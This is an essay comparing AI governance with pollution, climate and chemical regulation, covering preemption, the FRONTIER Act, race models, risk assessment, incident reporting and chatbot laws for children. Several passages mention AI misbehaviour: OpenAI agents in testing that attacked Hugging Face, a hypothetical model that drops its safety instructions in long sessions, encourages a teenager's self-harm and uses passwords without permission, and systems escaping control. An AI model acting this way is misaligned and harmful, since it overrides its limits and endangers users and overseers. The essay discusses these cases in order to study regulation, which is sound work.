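The president's veto gives Democrats a reason to begin with present harms. In March the White House published a list of what it wanted from Congress on AI. According to the Associated Press, the main items were protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans. None of these is about losing control of AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats might do well to align their bills with this list, though he thought it might be hard to do that and also satisfy their voters.

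### When a law on one harm blocks laws on another

Present and future harms can compete in legislation even when legislators have plenty of time for both. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws, so a legislator might accept weaker protection from present harms in exchange for a federal rule on advanced models.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state laws on both biased hiring software and advanced models. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

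In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and the secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The original version also barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

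Neither version of the bill would have stopped a state from regulating biased hiring software, so the bill did not trade protection against one kind of harm for protection against the other. A later compromise could make that trade, because technology companies want a single national standard and might accept federal audits of advanced models more readily if Congress also overrode state laws on chatbots and automated decisions. Someone who cared only about catastrophe might think this a good trade. Trahan's rule, under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further, would prevent it but would also deny the companies much of what they hope to gain.

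### How to tell the explanations apart

In Europe, duties on advanced AI models came before duties on AI used in hiring and credit. There are several possible explanations for this order, and most of them lead to different predictions about what will happen next.

If the speed of a rule depends mostly on how many companies it affects, any rule that affects thousands of them would probably be slow, whichever harm it concerns. Many organisations now use AI agents, so a law requiring them all to follow security standards would probably be delayed for the same reasons as the high-risk duties, even though it would be a response to the fear of rogue AI. Bans on nudification apps would still be quick because few companies sell them.

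Legislators may also find it easier to require paperwork than changes to a product. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly impose what Stephen Casper and his colleagues call process regulation, while the European high-risk duties also set standards for data quality and require human oversight. If this explanation is right, Congress would probably accept the FRONTIER Act's incident reports well before it accepted the power to suspend a model. A law that only required employers to register their hiring software would probably also pass fairly easily.

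If distraction is the cause, legislatures that debate catastrophic risks should pass fewer laws on present harms than they otherwise would. A researcher could test this by matching American states that debated a bill on advanced models with similar states that did not, and comparing how many bills on discrimination or surveillance each group passed before and after. The effect should be larger where legislatures have less time. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so a long debate about rogue agents would displace more bills there than in California, where legislators meet for most of the year. Counting hours of committee hearings would be better than counting laws passed, because a bill can fail for many reasons other than lack of time.

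The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from other influences, because companies fight hardest against the rules that cost them most. If Hanna and Bender are right to suspect that AI companies prefer to talk about catastrophe, the companies should resist audits of advanced models less than rules on present harms. A researcher could test this with the companies' lobbying records by comparing rules that would cost them similar amounts.

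Officials attribute the European delay to late standards, and the Digital Omnibus offers a simpler test of that explanation. It requires the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates. If they are ready and legislators postpone the duties on hiring and credit again, the explanation will no longer be believable.

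## How far the pollution record carries over to AI

Governments have a good record on CFCs and a poor one on carbon dioxide. Most people who look to pollution for guidance on AI use the carbon dioxide record, and they disagree about how poor it is. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls the response to climate change inadequate but enormous compared with the response to AI. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* treats the climate crisis as the leading example of countries failing to solve a shared problem. After an AI summit in Paris, Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, pointed out that the climate pledges made in the same city had not averted global warming.

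### Lessons from climate policy

In 2023 *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advised people worried about AI to build organisations and political relationships first, and to use them once better safety techniques exist. It argued by analogy that the public would never have accepted today's climate policies in 1975, because solar panels cost about 400 times as much then as in 2023. According to the essay, the serious risks from AI were likely to come later.

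An article in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental economics, disagrees about the time available. It calls AI "climate change on steroids" and says that work must begin immediately because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Its first lesson comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that an unlikely climate catastrophe could justify strong policy. If a loss ten times as large is one-fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss. If this pattern holds at every size, the rarest disasters matter most. But nobody has data on how quickly the probability of harm from AI falls as the size of the loss grows.

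The article's other three lessons are about more immediate problems. Developers of data centres should offer local benefits, as some solar companies do, since local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment. Governments should save part of any huge AI profits in a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil money. They should also plan for workers who lose their jobs. The first and second lessons may conflict, because winning local support for data centres could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

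Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance at Arcadia Impact, made a similar comparison in *What AI governance can learn from climate*, an essay she shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader who works on climate agreed with many of her parallels but wrote, "I don't think they offer a lot of actionable implications". Schwab conceded that she had mostly diagnosed the problem, and offered three proposals:

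- Make specific tests of a model's abilities legally binding before release. She thinks the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave officials measurable indicators.
- Make it costly to leave an international agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders, while countries can leave the Paris climate agreement for free.
- Take AI proposals to politicians through the networks that climate groups have already built.

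The first proposal rests on a doubtful reading of the ozone talks, because measured ozone loss influenced the later phase-out more than it influenced the 1987 agreement. The second proposal has better support and is the best answer to her critic, though a trade penalty works only if most of the important producers have joined.

Writers also disagree about what a disaster would change. Chatham House (2026) observes that lasting international rules more often follow a systemic failure than foresight, and cites Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner points to Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods, which changed little. The campaigner thinks a crisis brings change only when there is also a popular movement and ready-made ideas, and that AI policy lacks the movement. Both sources chose their examples selectively, so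 the examples can't show how often disasters lead to rules.

### Years instead of decades

Government scientists warned the White House about carbon dioxide in 1965, and 42 years passed before the Supreme Court confirmed that the EPA could regulate it. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect to have much less time than that.

Early action is easier to justify when the future harm is only a few years away, because discounting barely reduces the loss and most of the voters who pay for a precaution will still be alive to benefit from it.

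Changes in AI also make early action harder to get right. The 1965 forecast of carbon dioxide levels stayed useful for decades because the gas didn't change. A rule written in 2011 for the AI of the time would not cover most of the AI people use now.

### Whether harm from AI accumulates

Some harm from AI stops almost as quickly as sulphur dioxide clears. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch off a dangerous feature immediately. But people keep their copies of a downloadable model after its developer withdraws it. Harm can also build up unnoticed, as Bogen (2026) points out in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* A hiring program that always ranks certain candidates a little lower can do as much damage over time as one that openly rejects them.

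The danger from the most capable systems may also behave like a stock. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model it as

D = A − X

where A is the capability of the most advanced system and X is the level that safety research and institutions can handle. Whenever D is above zero there is some chance of disaster, and the chance rises, or at least doesn't fall, as D grows. Suppose companies working at full speed add 1 unit of capability a year, and safety work adds half a unit. D then grows by half a unit a year. If the companies halve their speed, D merely stays where it is, and so does the yearly danger. If they stop completely when D is 1, safety work needs two years to catch up.

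This is much like halving carbon dioxide emissions, except that good research might close the gap in a few years, whereas natural processes take centuries to remove the gas. Where harm accumulates, early action is worth more but harder to defend, because a slowdown brings no immediate relief. Nobody can yet measure A or X well enough to say how large the gap is.

### What to count

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it comes from, so governments can set limits in tonnes. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Christoph (2026) favours this measure in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* because cloud companies already meter and bill for compute, but admits that "Compute is not harm".

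Compute is also an unstable measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, designs and algorithms can make a model more capable without extra compute. A fixed threshold also soon covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ operations, it counted 2 and forecast between 45 and 148.

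Early action on advanced AI is harder because there is no agreed unit for measuring its future harms. Present harms are sometimes easier to measure. For example, an auditor can compare how often a program rejects men and women. With coal, the present harm was harder to measure. Chemists could measure carbon dioxide precisely, but nobody could say which deaths the soot had caused.

### Sources and substitutes

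According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, climate change has billions of emitters, whereas a handful of companies and perhaps "a dozen or two states" matter for advanced AI. Having so few actors makes early action easier, as it did for CFCs. But many present harms lack this advantage, since thousands of employers use hiring software, for example. It may not last for advanced models either. *Notes* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want governments to help society adapt as well. Climate activists long resisted adaptation, and in 1992 Al Gore called confidence in it "a kind of laziness".

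Substitutes are scarcer for AI than for fossil fuels. *To Address AI Risks* expresses doubt that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, whereas solar power can now be cheaper than coal. The campaigner adds that it is harder to ask people to give up AI's benefits, because nobody thought fossil fuels would cure cancer.

Some AI harms can be prevented without losing much that users want. An image generator that is blocked from undressing people can still do everything else, and customers don't want software agents that break into other companies' computers. Prevention is hardest when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. The knowledge of viruses that lets a model design vaccines may also let it help someone make a weapon, and no substitute can do only the vaccine work.

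*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success. Governments have neither a scientific consensus on the risk of extinction from AI nor a clear substitute for the technology.

### When rivals hold out

A country that refuses to cut carbon dioxide saves money and suffers only part of the resulting damage. With AI, governments also fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

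Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a state could still want to pause for selfish reasons. A simplified example, with invented chances of winning, shows how. Two equal states can each pause or race towards superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely. If only one races, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the racer wins 90% of the time. Set the value of winning at 1 and the cost of catastrophe at C. For a state whose rival has paused,

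value of pausing = 0.5

value of racing = 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C

so it should pause if C is above about 1.8. If its rival races, it faces some danger whatever it does. Racing too would restore its even chance of winning, but would raise the risk of catastrophe to about 28%. It should then pause only if C is above about 2.2. Between 1.8 and 2.2, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, and the outcome depends on trust.

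In Roussel and colleagues' fuller model, evenly matched states are the most likely to race. States are more willing to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage or when they are less sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure comes from surveys of experts. A leader who expects little harm from racing will race even if the true harm is enormous.

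The shared danger gives rivals a reason for restraint that carbon dioxide doesn't, because a state that caused a catastrophe would suffer it too. But cheating is harder to detect, because a company can keep a new model secret, whereas scientists can sample the air for CFCs. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests inspecting data centres and computer code. It also notes that negotiators rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

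The campaigner thinks AI policymakers may be too quick to assume that China won't cooperate. China refused binding climate targets for years, yet it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. But China profits from making solar panels, so its doing so is weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI. Rivalry between countries hardly matters for many present harms, since no country gains a strategic lead by letting its banks use AI to reject loan applicants unfairly.

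### Measuring a risk and deciding to accept it

Bogen thinks chemicals are a neglected comparison for AI, because they can also do immediate and gradual harm that is hard to measure. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and manufacturers put PFAS into raincoats and food packaging. Public research took decades to catch up. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products.

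In the 1970s American agencies often reached very different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same studies. In 1983 the National Research Council responded with a report that people call the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, which estimates a harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. An assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the hazard. For a companion chatbot, this might be whether constant flattery can harm a child.
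2. Find out how the harm changes with the dose, such as hours of use.
3. Estimate how many people receive each dose.
4. Combine these to describe the overall risk and the uncertainty.

Someone accountable to the public can then decide whether that risk is acceptable. By contrast, OpenAI itself looked into its agents' crash in early July and went on testing them.

The separation is never complete, because assessors have to make assumptions. Suppose 100 units of a chemical cause cancer in 1% of people, and 10 million people receive 1 unit each. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 1,000 of them will get cancer. If doses below 10 units are harmless, none will. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumption that risk is proportional to dose for radiation, without citing new evidence. As Bogen puts it, "whoever controls the default assumptions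 controls the conclusions". Separating the two jobs at least makes it easier to see who chose an assumption and why.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that constantly refining measurements could become a permanent excuse for delay. Bogen shares some of that worry and wants action now on narrow systems, such as hiring software, whose effects officials can already measure. She also acknowledges that a small change to an AI model can alter its safety, and that limits on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression. The Red Book's second step, dose-response assessment, is also hard to apply to an AI system that escapes control, because there is no obvious dose. The method therefore suits the risks from chatbots and hiring programs better than the risk of extinction.

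### Audits, lawsuits, chatbots and open models

Like a pollution remedy, an AI measure may remove a shared cause of two harms, move the harm elsewhere, or serve one aim while hindering another.

Outside audits, like the red teaming that Tokson and colleagues describe, can cover present and future harms at once. But if auditors examine only the products a company sells, the danger can move to the models it runs internally, much as tall chimneys moved sulphur away from instruments on the ground. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. American chemical law partly avoids this gap because, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the EPA oversees new chemicals during research and test marketing, before they go on general sale.

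Liability can discourage both kinds of harm, but only if victims can sue and prove the cause. California's SB 243 lets people injured by a companion chatbot sue its operator. New York's new law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026). Bogen suggests learning from toxic-substance lawsuits, where the law sometimes presumes the cause or makes the company disprove it. That could help a job applicant who can't inspect the software that rejected her. But liability may also move risky work to small companies with little money to lose.

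Limits on companion chatbots for children mainly address a present harm, and they could move it elsewhere if teenagers switch to a foreign service or download a model with no safeguards. Tech:NYC, an industry group, objects that the wording of New York's law is vague and could cut children off from tools that help them learn (The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*). Checking ages also requires collecting personal information, though companies must delete it after use, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

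Banning open-weight models would make it harder to misuse a dangerous model, but it would also concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn, and stop outside researchers from examining how the models work. If only one country adopted the ban, its residents could still download models from elsewhere. Restricting only the models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would keep more of the benefits of open models, provided the test was good.

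### A case of agreement: incident reports

Companies often learn about a failure that another company could have warned them about. This is a cause of both present and future harms, and incident reporting addresses it.

Suppose a developer sells the same model to two companies, one that runs a companion chatbot and one that runs an agent for repairing software. The model follows its safety instructions at first but begins to ignore them in very long sessions. Six hours into a session, the chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. If the chatbot company reports this and a public office warns the software company, the software company can limit the length of its agent's sessions before the agent starts using passwords without permission.

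Current laws would treat these as unrelated. Developers of advanced models in New York will have to report critical harm, or signs of an increased risk of it, within 72 hours (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). One teenager's injury would fall far below the threshold for critical harm.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires chatbot companies to report each year on their safety procedures and on how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year (Loring, 2025, *AI Regulatory Update*). A referral made in January 2027 might therefore go unreported until July 2028. Officials also most need to know how often this safeguard failed, but the referral count only shows how often it operated.

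A joint system would need a low threshold for reporting injuries to individuals, and a form that records the model and what went wrong. Officials would receive many trivial reports and need staff to sort them, but better reporting on chatbots would not weaken reporting on agents.

A reporting deadline would not have been enough at OpenAI. A 72-hour rule might have led the company to report the July crash before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff who didn't understand the crash might have reported it as an ordinary fault.

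### A case of conflict: remembering what a child said

New York's two chatbot laws are in tension. Since November 2025, the state has required companion chatbots to have protocols for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. From January 2027, chatbots may not use what a minor said about their health or personal life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before, according to Legal 500.

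A 15-year-old might tell a chatbot on Monday that she sees no future for herself, then start a new session on Thursday and ask for help dividing her belongings among her friends. Together, the two messages are alarming, but someone who saw only the second might think she was moving house. A chatbot that can't draw on Monday's conversation is more likely to miss the danger.

The limit on memory still has a good purpose. A chatbot that remembers a lonely child's troubles can use them to keep her talking, and thieves can steal whatever a company stores. Legislators could reduce the conflict by letting a separate safety program use earlier sessions only to check for signs of danger. The company would still have to keep the records, so some risk to privacy would remain.

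Detecting attacks raises the same problem for adults. Someone could ask for the parts of a dangerous procedure in 20 harmless-looking conversations over two months. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days would never see all 20 together. Suppose it keeps every conversation for a year and monitors 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, reviewers will read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people to find the nine.

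Most people would probably accept searches of companies' records to prevent mass murder, but not to catch shoplifters. A law could therefore limit which crimes justify a search, who may read the results and how long companies keep the records. But a later government could loosen those limits, and the records would already exist.

### Rules for a technology that changes within months

Christoph proposes capping the total compute that developers may use for high-stakes training, much as America capped sulphur dioxide emissions. Developers would buy and sell permits, and those with better safeguards would need fewer. For example, a training run that uses 100 units might need 80 permits if an independent evaluation went well and 150 if it went badly. He cites Europe's carbon market, which began with too many permits, though the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%.

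The objection is that a ton of sulphur dioxide stays the same from year to year, while a unit of compute yields more ability over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a constant cap would allow eight times as much after three years. Developers could also split their work into smaller runs to avoid the rules. Because evaluators' judgements would determine how many permits a company had to buy, companies would press evaluators for favourable judgements, which is close to the problem the Red Book tried to solve. The cap would also do little about biased hiring software, since a small program can be as unfair as a large one.

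Regular scientific reviews helped governments strengthen the ozone treaty. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) recommends a similar approach for AI, with rules that improve as people learn, and traces the idea to environmental policy. A review every four years, as under the ozone treaty, would be far too slow for models that improve as fast as Anthropic's. But standards that changed every year might never be ready, and late technical standards have already delayed Europe's duties for AI used in hiring and credit. Regulators could review tests and thresholds often and leave the basic duties alone, so that a company always knows it must test for bias even if the approved test changes.

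Officials also need the power to tighten rules without starting again, as governments can under the ozone treaty. New York, for example, lets its attorney general prohibit further chatbot features for minors by regulation. Adjustments to the ozone treaty take about six months to bind its members, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model that caused concern. Officials who can act faster can also make mistakes sooner, and their successors may reverse the rules, as happened with the EPA's limits on carbon dioxide from cars. One compromise is to let emergency restrictions take effect immediately but lapse after a year unless the legislature confirms them, though a busy or divided legislature might let a good rule lapse.

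*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to respond later. This approach limits the damage from badly designed early rules and fits the pace of AI better than a detailed statute. But governments would still have to give their new experts legal powers before an emergency. Otherwise officials might recognise a dangerous model in time but only be able to ask its developer to stop.
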